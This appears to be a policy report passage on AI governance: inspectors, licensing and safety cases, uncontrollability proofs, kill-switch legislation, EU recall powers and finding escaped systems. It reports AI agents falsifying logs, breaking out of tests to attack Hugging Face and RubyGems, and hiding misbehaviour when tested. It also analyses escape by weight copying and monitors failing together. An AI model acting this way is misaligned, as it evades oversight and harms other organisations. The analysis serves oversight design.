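Inspectors who work inside the company would be more dependable. The US nuclear regulator stations inspectors permanently at power plants. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. Between audits, they would see how the company uses its models and could notice when staff dismissed an alarm. But Anthropic is doing this voluntarily and could stop. A statute could require every large developer to admit inspectors who answer to the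 government.

Inspectors would need access to logs, the records of what a model did during real work. These are more likely than test results to expose a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. But the logs can be enormous, and agents may falsify them, as some did at OpenAI. The developer would have to record the agents' actions on a system the agents could not alter, and keep the records long enough for an inspector to read them. Even accurate logs cover only what has already happened, so a model waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave could have a clean record.

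## Could governments require permission before a dangerous system is built?

Under prior approval, a company may not begin an activity until an authority permits it, whereas an auditor can inspect only what the company has already built. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes a regime in which a company cannot sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until experiments have shown, to a regulator's satisfaction, that it is safe.

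Requiring prior approval shifts the burden of proof from the government to the company. Normally, a government has to show that a product is dangerous before it can stop the company, so the company carries on if the evidence is inconclusive. Under prior approval, the company has to wait until it can show that the product is safe enough. This difference matters most for risks like loss of control, where the evidence is usually inconclusive.

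### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of a drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to object. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended this to 180 days and required trials of whether drugs work.

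The FDA takes six to ten months to review an application to sell a new drug, and the application usually includes results from trials with thousands of patients. A company also needs FDA clearance before first giving an experimental drug to people, so the law covers dangerous research as well as sales.

An aircraft manufacturer agrees on ground and flight tests with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and may produce the aircraft once the design has passed them. *Certified Safe* takes this as its main model because of American aviation's safety record. But the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes abroad that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The agency had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. A regulator without enough experts can end up approving a design based on what the company tells it.

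Nuclear power is the closest precedent for permission to build. An American company traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it, though it can now apply for both together. A reactor under construction has no fuel in it, so the regulator can still refuse the second permit before there is any danger of a meltdown. A half-trained AI model may already be able to break into computers, and a thief can copy it, so permission to train a model resembles permission to load a reactor's fuel.

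### Danger before release

The United States already has something close to an approval system for AI releases. In June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing such models as "voluntary" in name only. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* instead proposes mandatory, independent review with ongoing oversight.

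Third Way's reviewers would have to answer "Is this model safe to release?" That question would not have come up for the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face, because the prototype was not meant for release.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, cite that attack to argue that the law has to cover development itself, because the harm came from badly designed experiments before any outsider had access to the models. Better isolation might have contained the agents, but they doubt that any isolation would hold a sufficiently powerful model that was trying to get out. The obvious answer is to avoid such experiments until control methods improve, but no company wants to do this alone, because a rival that kept going might gain a permanent lead. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want policymakers to oversee the development of scientifically based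 protocols for AI research.

Their argument does not depend on the possibility of human extinction, and they call press coverage of that possibility a distraction. Someone who thinks AI will never permanently escape human control could still support their proposal, because badly run tests have already harmed other companies.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards should cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Apollo Research expects that developers may never release some of their most advanced systems, because a company can gain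 more by using them to speed up its own research.

Biology offers a model for regulating research that nobody intends to sell. As *AI and biosecurity* (2024) points out, governments do not rely on scientists' voluntary promises to keep live Ebola virus safe in laboratories, and some studies need formal review before they start. A similar rule for AI might require a developer to get approval before it tests hacking agents with their safeguards off. Reviewers would ask how the company had isolated the machines, who would monitor the test, and who would have the authority to stop it.

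### A licence step by step

*Certified Safe* describes a hypothetical agency, the Federal AI Administration, that would control training and deployment through a series of required approvals.

The law first needs a **trigger** that determines which systems require permission. *Certified Safe* uses planned training compute above 10²⁶ operations and lets the agency add smaller models with unusual designs. That threshold would now miss many leading models, as it does in the American reporting laws, so a licensing law would need a lower or broader one. The trigger also has to apply before training is complete. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) already counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started a large enough training run.

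The developer then applies for permission to train. It describes the model's design and data, the planned computation, and its safety and security measures. It also predicts what the model will be able to do at several checkpoints during training. If the model turned out to be far more capable than predicted, that would show the developer did not understand its own project well enough, and the agency would have a reason to pause it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives another reason to start this early: someone could steal or leak a model before the developer deployed it.

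During training, the agency and the developer agree on what the developer must show and which experiments would show it. The developer presents the results in a **safety case**, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Safety cases are common in the British nuclear industry. In a safety case for a hacking test, the developer might claim that the agents cannot harm outsiders for three reasons: the agents have no route to the internet, a monitor would detect an attempt to find one, and staff would stop the test within minutes of an alarm. The developer needs separate evidence for each reason. All three safeguards failed at OpenAI, and a reviewer who had asked staff to rehearse the alarm procedure might have found the weakness in the third before the test began.

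A board of outside machine-learning experts and agency officials conducts an independent review and can block the project at each gate. The board needs to see the model and its logs as well as the developer's summary, or it will repeat the FAA's mistake of relying too heavily on what Boeing told it.

Approval comes with conditions, such as who may use the model, for what, and with which safeguards. Internal use needs its own check because, as *Certified Safe* acknowledges, a company could secretly use a model internally before the agency had cleared it. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Ben Lorica (2026), a data scientist who is generally cautious about new regulation, considers it fairly practical to require developers to evaluate an internal model before they use it to build its successor. But he asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model had met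 them, which a licensing agency could do.

Refusing permission works best before training. If a regulator rejects a finished model, the weights still exist, and the developer has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars and will press hard for approval. The law should also list the permitted grounds for refusal. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, China's algorithm registry began as a light requirement that applied after deployment, but regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety.

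A developer that is refused permission can **appeal**. American courts generally ask whether an agency followed the law and gave adequate reasons, and leave most scientific judgements to the agency. The model would normally stay switched off during the appeal. Appeals tend to correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, because a wrongly refused company knows it has been wronged and has lawyers, while the people a wrongly approved model might harm do not know they are at risk. A law could partly correct this by letting any board member who disagrees with an approval send it to a second panel.

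An approval review as long as the FDA's could outlast the product, since OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 between June and November 2026. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls about 2.4-fold during a six-month review. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues against a sweeping approval system and for voluntary cooperation between companies and government testers. Cooperation is quicker, but it gives the testers no way to stop a company that disagrees with them.

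An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, mentions a design that could save time, in which the developer would get a single licence before development began and have to keep meeting its terms through training and deployment. The developer could make routine updates without a new application but would have to return to the board for a large jump in capability.

### Three million clean trials

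The hardest part of a safety case is showing that something very rare will not happen. Suppose a model has an unknown chance *p* of a dangerous failure each time it does a task. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* that would make a clean record very unlikely, say less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a million, the developer needs about three million clean trials.

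AI has an advantage here over drugs and aircraft, because a developer can copy the model and test the copies at the same time. The times below assume 10,000 copies, each completing one trial an hour.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 hour |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 34 years |

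One failure in a million may still be far too many, because a model given ten million tasks a day could fail ten times a day. If a single failure appears during testing, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim. If the developer retrains the model to fix the problem, it must start the trials again because the retrained model is a different model.

A worse difficulty than the number of trials is that the result holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Three million variations on 1,000 scenarios may provide little more evidence than 1,000 trials. Suppose one real task in 10,000 offers the model a genuine chance to escape, no test does, and the model takes half of those chances. Its real failure rate is then one in 20,000, which is 50 times the limit that three million clean trials seemed to establish. This is a practical concern because some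 models can detect when they are being tested.

Other industries also can't detect every rare harm through testing, and they deal with this in different ways. The FDA approves drugs even though trials can't detect their rarest side effects. It can do this because the benefits to patients are large, the harm is limited to people who take the drug, and the company can withdraw it later. But nobody can reliably withdraw an AI model once its weights have spread.

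Aircraft engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion flight hours. They could never test for that directly, so they rely on knowing how the parts work and on backups that fail independently. A safety case for AI can also use independent backups. To show directly that an agent escapes less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer would need 30,000 trials without an escape. The developer could instead establish the same limit by showing that the isolation fails less than 1% of the time and that the monitor misses less than 1% of escapes, which would take about 300 trials for each.

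That advantage disappears if the two barriers can fail together. An agent that takes over the server running the monitor gets past both. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, it may share the flaw it is supposed to catch. Engineers understand the parts of an aircraft well enough to rule out most shared causes of failure, but nobody yet understands the inside of a large AI model that well. For now, it is easier to make a strong safety case for a model that is too weak to escape than for one that could escape but is expected not to.

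### Is advanced AI uncontrollable in principle?

Some researchers think no safety case for a sufficiently advanced system could ever succeed. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people can never fully control advanced AI and can hope at best for safer AI. Yampolskiy considers this limit decisive because partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake.

The best-known mathematical argument is in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), which appeared in a journal in 2021. The argument builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can answer this correctly for every program and input.

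No checker can determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people. If one existed, it could also be used to determine whether any harmless program *T* ever finishes. We would write a new program that runs *T* and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm only if *T* finishes, so checking it for harm would reveal whether *T* finishes. Turing showed that it is impossible to determine this for every *T*.

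The proof is correct, but it applies to a checker that has to handle every possible program. It does not show that any particular program is impossible to check. For example, a program that only prints "hello" will clearly stop. The paper compares containment to the busy beaver problem, which asks which program of a given size writes the most symbols before it stops. No method solves this for all sizes, but some sizes can be solved. In 2016 about 40 programs in the five-state class were still unresolved, and in 2024 an online group of researchers settled the whole class with a computer-checked proof.

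A licensing agency needs a checker that never approves a dangerous system, even if it refuses some safe ones. Turing's theorem does not rule out such a checker, because it can answer "not proven". If the burden of proof is on the developer, the agency does not have to be able to judge every possible program. The developer has to submit a system designed so that people can check it, and the agency can reject any other kind.

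*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes how to design an AI system that is guaranteed to obey a set of rules. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of output, so it always finishes that step. If a filter checks each output and replaces any that break the rules with a harmless one, the combined system always obeys the rules. Running the model in a loop, as an agent, removes the guarantee that it will finish, but limiting the number of steps restores it. The filter is hard to write because it would have to recognise harm in any output, and nobody can define harm precisely enough for that. Testing every possible input instead is infeasible, because an input of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible values.

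Alfonseca and colleagues know that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence would be useful because it was not restricted in this way. This is a real trade-off between usefulness and verifiability, but it is a weaker claim than impossibility. They also acknowledge that people use billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe.

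Yampolskiy accepts that researchers could in theory design a particular AI system to be safe, but doubts that they will. At a large AI conference in 2020, perhaps 100 of 10,000 people attended the safety workshop. If safety researchers are 1% of the field and ten times as productive as everyone else, they have about a 9% chance of building the first human-level AI. This rough estimate assumes that developers may build whatever they like. A licensing requirement would change that, because nobody could lawfully build a system without regard to safety.

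Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a newer version of the argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper leaves open that people might verify one fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system will still be safe after it modifies itself. Having a second AI system supervise the first does not help, because the supervisor would need checking too.

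The proof again covers all possible modifications, but an agency could permit only those it can check. Aviation regulators already do this when a manufacturer changes an approved design. A licence could forbid a model to alter its own weights and require approval for each new version. Gumbau Mezquita would reply that such a system is no longer fully general. The proof is therefore a strong reason not to license a system that rewrites itself every hour, but it does not show that every powerful system is uncontrollable.

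No theorem has established the strong claim that control is impossible in principle. That is little comfort, because a system can still be uncontrollable in practice if nobody has found out how to control it.

### Calls for a prohibition

If nobody could control a dangerous AI system once it was built, the only useful rule would be a ban on building it. Monitoring, shutdown orders and conditions on use are useful only if somebody can still control the system, so an honest licensing board would have to refuse every application.

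In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

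The ban in the statement can be lifted, so it resembles a requirement for prior approval with an extremely high standard of proof. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. A licensing board could approve a system after hearing from a few experts, while the statement requires most of the scientific community to agree and the public to consent. It does not specify who would decide whether these conditions had been met.

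Lorica objects that nobody has defined what such laws would forbid. Some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI. Lorica asks whether this would include a coding agent that improves a training program, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Without a clear and enforceable definition, companies would not know what was illegal. Another problem with "superintelligence" is that the term describes what a system can do, which people may learn only after they have built it.

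A legislature could ban something it can measure, such as training above a compute threshold or the use of AI agents to run AI research without human approval. Laws often work this way. Speed limits, for example, restrict how fast people drive in order to prevent accidents. But a measurable limit will forbid some harmless projects and allow some dangerous ones.

Another objection is that scientists may never agree on whether a system is safe if nobody is allowed to build it. They could study weaker systems during a ban, but methods that control a weak system might fail on a stronger one. A ban could therefore become permanent without anyone choosing it. Supporters might reply that developers should not go ahead if researchers cannot find convincing evidence of safety. Whether that is right depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is and how much people would lose by doing without superintelligence,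 and a rule about the burden of proof cannot settle either question.

Like a licensing system, a ban would also need someone to track large training runs, inspect developers, and decide whether borderline projects were legal. Without an agency to do this, a government would have trouble enforcing a ban even at home. If it already had a licensing agency, it could tighten the licensing standard into a ban fairly quickly.

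## Can a government stop a system that is already running?

A licensing board can refuse permission for a system only before the developer runs it. If a running system turns out to be dangerous, somebody has to stop it before it gets beyond the developer's reach. That gives a simple condition for success:

*d* + *c* + *s* < *e*.

Here *d* is the time it takes to detect the problem, *c* the time to decide what to do, and *s* the time to carry out the stop. The time the system needs to escape is *e*, for example by copying its weights to outside machines and starting to run there. Both *d* and *e* start when the system begins doing whatever would lead to its escape.

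The escape time, *e*, could be very short. One terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A system that already had access to its own weights and somewhere to send them would finish copying itself before most officials could meet. If it first had to find a security flaw or get money to rent computers, *e* might be days or weeks.

| Part of the condition | What a law can do about it |
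|---|---|
| Detection (*d*) | Require monitoring, and make staff pass alarms on quickly |
| Decision (*c*) | Name the official who decides, and define the trigger in advance |
| Stopping (*s*) | Require a shutdown mechanism, backups for essential users, and drills |
| Escape (*e*) | Lengthen it by requiring isolation and limits on outgoing data |

Law can do most about the decision, because a legislature can settle almost everything beforehand. It can do less about detection, since a statute can require a company to report an alarm within hours but can't ensure that a monitoring tool detects a model that hides its actions well. Lengthening *e* may be the easiest improvement. If a developer limited the outgoing connection to one megabit per second, the same terabyte would take about three months. A company serving millions of customers needs more bandwidth than that, but it could impose the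 limit on the machines it uses for dangerous tests.

In the July break-in, the main delay was in detection. OpenAI's first monitoring alarm came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, but no official knew of it. The case also shows that a system can do harm without escaping. As far as anyone has reported, the agents did not copy their weights elsewhere, so OpenAI could still have switched them off after the damage was done.

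The developer can stop its own system faster than anyone else can. A law could require a test to halt automatically when an alarm goes off, and to stay halted until someone has explained the alarm. A shutdown order from the government is a backup in case the developer misses the problem, disagrees that there is one, or doesn't want to lose the revenue.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

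The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If an hour on a leading chip costs $2 and delivers 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, a little below the threshold in the state reporting laws. If the price of computing halved, the bill's threshold would rise to 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, even as better algorithms reduced the computation that a dangerous model needs. Homeland Security could correct for this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do every year.

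Within 90 days, the department would have to write rules requiring companies to be able to stop a system's inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. It would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability, or moving essential services to a backup or an earlier version.

Four kinds of event count as a "covered incident":

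- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second requires any harm, so the department could act while a problem was still small. The fourth is far broader than the strict definition of loss of control. An AI coding system that wiped a company's database against instructions would probably qualify. The bill addresses this breadth by requiring the department's order to be proportionate, which leaves much to the judgment of the official who signs it.

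The weakest part of the bill's timing is that a company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The department could learn of the incident sooner from a victim or a newspaper, and it could issue subpoenas, but the company could lawfully wait all 15 days while *d* grew by two weeks.

The decision could be much quicker. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident "has occurred". The order then takes effect without a judge's approval. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied.

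The company must also keep the system's weights and records of its behaviour, which investigators will need. Somebody could steal the stored copy, but ordering the company to delete it would provide little assurance, because nobody can verify that every copy is gone.

Defying an order would cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it could afford to defy an order for some time. The department could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court. Under the bill, a technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a kill switch that failed in an emergency because of a software fault might cost the company nothing. The bill does not require drills to find such faults, though the department's rules could.

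### Would the bill have covered the July break-in?

Lieu and Moran presented the bill as an answer to the problems caused by the attack on Hugging Face (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The drafters were probably thinking of a product that goes wrong while customers are using it.

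This may explain why the bill fits the attack so badly. The bill counts an event as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws.) Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties.

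Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents that have broken into another company are no longer in one. It could also argue that OpenAI sells other systems that easily pass the revenue test, so a court might decide that the company's duties extend to its unreleased models. But the bill has no such definition for "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the agents were still carrying out their test when they attacked. If the government had to win this argument before acting, it would lose the time that the bill is supposed to save.

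The department could not easily fix the problem by itself. It can update the definitions that determine which companies and technologies the law applies to, but not the definition of an incident, which contains the exclusion for testing.

There is good reason for some exclusion, because testers provoke models into bad behaviour every day, and companies would test less if each success led to a federal report and a possible shutdown. Congress could avoid discouraging tests by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment, since the developer's purpose matters little to the victim once an agent reaches somebody else's computers.

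In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If the bill does not pass by then, he will have to introduce it again. House Democrats had just elected him caucus chair, which will give him a say in the party's agenda from January.

### Anthropic's draft and the need for a judge

Anthropic has proposed a different way to decide, in a confidential draft bill that it circulated in Congress before Politico published it in October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The expected harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and it would have to come from a biological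 weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

*Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026) sets out the procedure. An outside evaluator who finds such a risk has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Commerce decides whether to take the evidence to a federal court, where a single judge decides whether to block the model. No other agency could suspend it.

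*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of not issuing the order. He thinks a court order would probably be harder to get under this bill than under existing law.

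This procedure could work for a planned release, because a release can be delayed for a week while a judge decides. It is poorly suited to a model that is escaping, though escape is one of the three dangers the draft lists. The evaluator's 72 hours alone are more than thirty times as long as it takes to copy a terabyte. The draft also requires an imminent catastrophe. A model caught disabling its own monitoring might not immediately threaten 50 people, and by the time Commerce could show that it did, the model might be out of reach. Under the Kill Switch Act, disabling the monitoring would be enough. But the draft would let the government act before anything had gone wrong if evaluators found that an unreleased model could help make a biological weapon, whereas the Kill Switch Act would require an incident first.

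Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved, since the government used export controls against its newest models in June. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it worries about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. Hashim also says the draft has good provisions on company security and on containment failures.

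After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. He suggested later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. A law could also combine the two approaches by letting officials order a stop of a few days and requiring a court's approval for anything longer. The company would lose a few days' revenue if the officials were wrong, and the judge would not have to rule while the model was still running.

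### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Union already has a power of this kind in force. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act (European Commission), the Commission may request that a developer reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, or withdraw or recall it, and it can fine a company that refuses. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission can demand documents, test a model or have others test it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers.

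On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By early December it had not come close to doing so. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that OpenAI and Anthropic first supplied documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

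On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. That was 18 weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August.

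The attacks were over and both companies were answering questions, so the slow pace doesn't prove that the Commission would be slow in an emergency. But the usual sequence of requests, evaluation and dialogue suits a product with a persistent defect better than a system that might escape within hours. The text does allow the Commission to skip the dialogue.

Its power may not extend to systems that are still being tested, either. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers told Euronews that the summer's incidents therefore fall outside the law. Bloomberg's sources disagreed and said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Nobody has tested either reading in court.

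Even a successful recall would have a limited effect, because Article 93 concerns the European market. If the Commission withdrew a model, Europeans could no longer buy access to it, but the developer could keep running it in California. The withdrawal might protect European hospitals from a faulty product, but not from an agent that attacked them over the internet from an American data centre.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
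|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must establish | An incident has occurred | A catastrophe is foreseeable and imminent | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Who decides | Homeland Security | A federal judge | European Commission |
| When the company can object | After the order takes effect | Before | Usually before |
| What the order stops | The running of the model | Its release or use | Its availability in the EU |
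| Status | In committee | Under revision in October 2026 | In force |

A group of European organisations and researchers, including Stuart Russell, has urged EU leaders to use every measure available, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they also ask the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about themselves. This second request matters more for speed, because an official who has to rely on the developer's account must wait for it before deciding.

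### Objections to a kill switch

Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, who favours mandatory reporting of attacks, has warned against a kill switch, according to The New York Sun. The July attack gives this view some support. Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by the time OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own test, so a federal order to OpenAI would have come too late. Reporting shortens *d*, which was the main difficulty in July, whereas the power to give orders mostly shortens *c*.

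Few victims are as capable as Hugging Face, though. A small hospital could not have expelled hundreds of cooperating agents, and if agents attacked a thousand organisations at once, stopping them at the source would be much easier than defending each organisation. A shutdown order is of little use unless attacks are reported early, so a government that wanted the kill switch would also need Delangue's reporting rule.

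Another objection is that the United States can already act, as it did against Anthropic's models in June. Lieu's office replies that the Commerce Department had to make "awkward" use of an export law, which probably would not cover a model in internal testing. Officials who have to search for a legal basis during an emergency also lose time and may choose one that a court later rejects.

Some people in the industry worry that such powers will slow American companies down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, answers that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Customers may well trust an AI agent with more important work if somebody can reliably stop it. But drivers control their own brakes, so the comparison suits the first half of the bill better than the second, which would give the government a brake pedal too. The sponsors cite a poll in which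 86% of voters favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that also concerns the first half.

A sudden shutdown could hurt people who depend on the system. The bill requires Homeland Security to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, and the bill's milder steps would often be enough. But reverting to an earlier version of a model may not remove the flaw, and a hospital that has never practised working without its AI system will struggle on the first day. If officials expect an order to do serious harm, they will hesitate, and *c* will grow. Regular drills would therefore speed up the decision as well as the shutdown.

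A shutdown order works only if the company can still carry it out. Supporters also admit that the bill is not enough for the worst cases. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, backed the bill as a great step but said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction.

### When the copies are somewhere else

Even if a developer obeys a shutdown order within a minute, the order stops only the copies on machines that the developer controls.

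If the developer has published the weights, thousands of people may have lawful copies. The Kill Switch Act would not cover most of them, because they don't earn $500 million a year from the model. Homeland Security could widen the definition, since the bill requires it to consider how companies make weights available. But it would still have to find each holder, and many would be abroad.

If a thief has the model's weights, the government does not know whom to order to shut the system down. A foreign intelligence service that had stolen them would ignore the order anyway. The developer might not know about the theft.

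A system that has copied itself to outside machines poses a different problem, because there may be no one in charge of it. The government could still give orders to the machines' owners. A large cloud company could find and close a suspicious customer account within hours, but the owner of a hijacked office computer might not know it was running anything unusual.

Removing most copies of a system may not stop it for long. If a system had 10,000 copies and the authorities removed 99.9% of them, ten would remain. If the number then doubled every week, there would be 10,000 again in about ten weeks. A real system could not grow so steadily, because it would have to keep finding suitable chips and avoiding detection. But the calculation shows why authorities would have to keep searching for copies after an apparently successful operation, and why it matters so much whether a model can reproduce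 without help.

### Finding a system that has escaped

After an AI system escapes, its developer can no longer see what it is doing. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that independent monitors look for escaped systems using open-source intelligence, which draws conclusions from information that anyone can obtain. Investigators already use it to document human rights abuses and track weapons programmes.

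Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts and listed 12 kinds of trace. They would give priority to three:

- conversations that users have posted online, in which an AI system deceives or manipulates someone
- internet records showing that a system has made unexpected connections or copied itself to new machines
- differences between what a system tells its operators and what it actually does

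They are most confident about a less public trace, the requests that an agent relying on a leading model has to send to one of a few cloud providers. Those providers can see traffic that nobody else can. Monitoring that traffic would catch an escaped agent that still used a company's model over the internet, but not one running its own weights on local machines.

Bollinger and colleagues conclude that monitors who have only public information cannot spot a loss of control as it happens, or be very sure that one has occurred. Companies hold many of the records that would help most. The researchers rate the detection of unexpected copying as barely feasible from public information but highly feasible if regulators have access to private data. A law can provide that access by requiring cloud companies to keep certain records and share them in an emergency.

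The events of 2026 suggest that outsiders can detect attacks by AI agents but may take a long time. Hugging Face identified the July attack before OpenAI did. But another attack by OpenAI's agents, on the software library RubyGems, took place in May, and outside researchers published an account of it only on 11 September, according to Cornelißen. A four-month delay is too long for a shutdown order to be useful.

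False alarms would also be a problem. One sign on the list is activity that is faster or longer than a person could manage, but ordinary software also works around the clock, and Bollinger and colleagues consider this sign easy to imitate. They recommend giving more weight to agents that do far more than their task requires or use very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. Their framework had not been tried on a real loss of control when they wrote, because nobody had confirmed one.

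### Planning for the emergency

Once monitors find an escaped system, somebody has to act against the machines and networks it depends on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a plan for this, focused on disasters in which regaining control is extremely costly but still possible.

Gruetzemacher first separates accidents from adversaries. In an accident, no system is trying to defeat its overseers. Several AI systems might react to one another so quickly that they exhaust a power supply or a financial market before people can intervene. The right tool is a circuit breaker, which works automatically and is easy to reset. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a measurement leaves the safe range. A circuit breaker for AI systems should also disconnect them if it breaks.

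An adversarial system adapts to whatever people do, and may wait for them to relax. Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, with more senior officials authorising each step. Authorities would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

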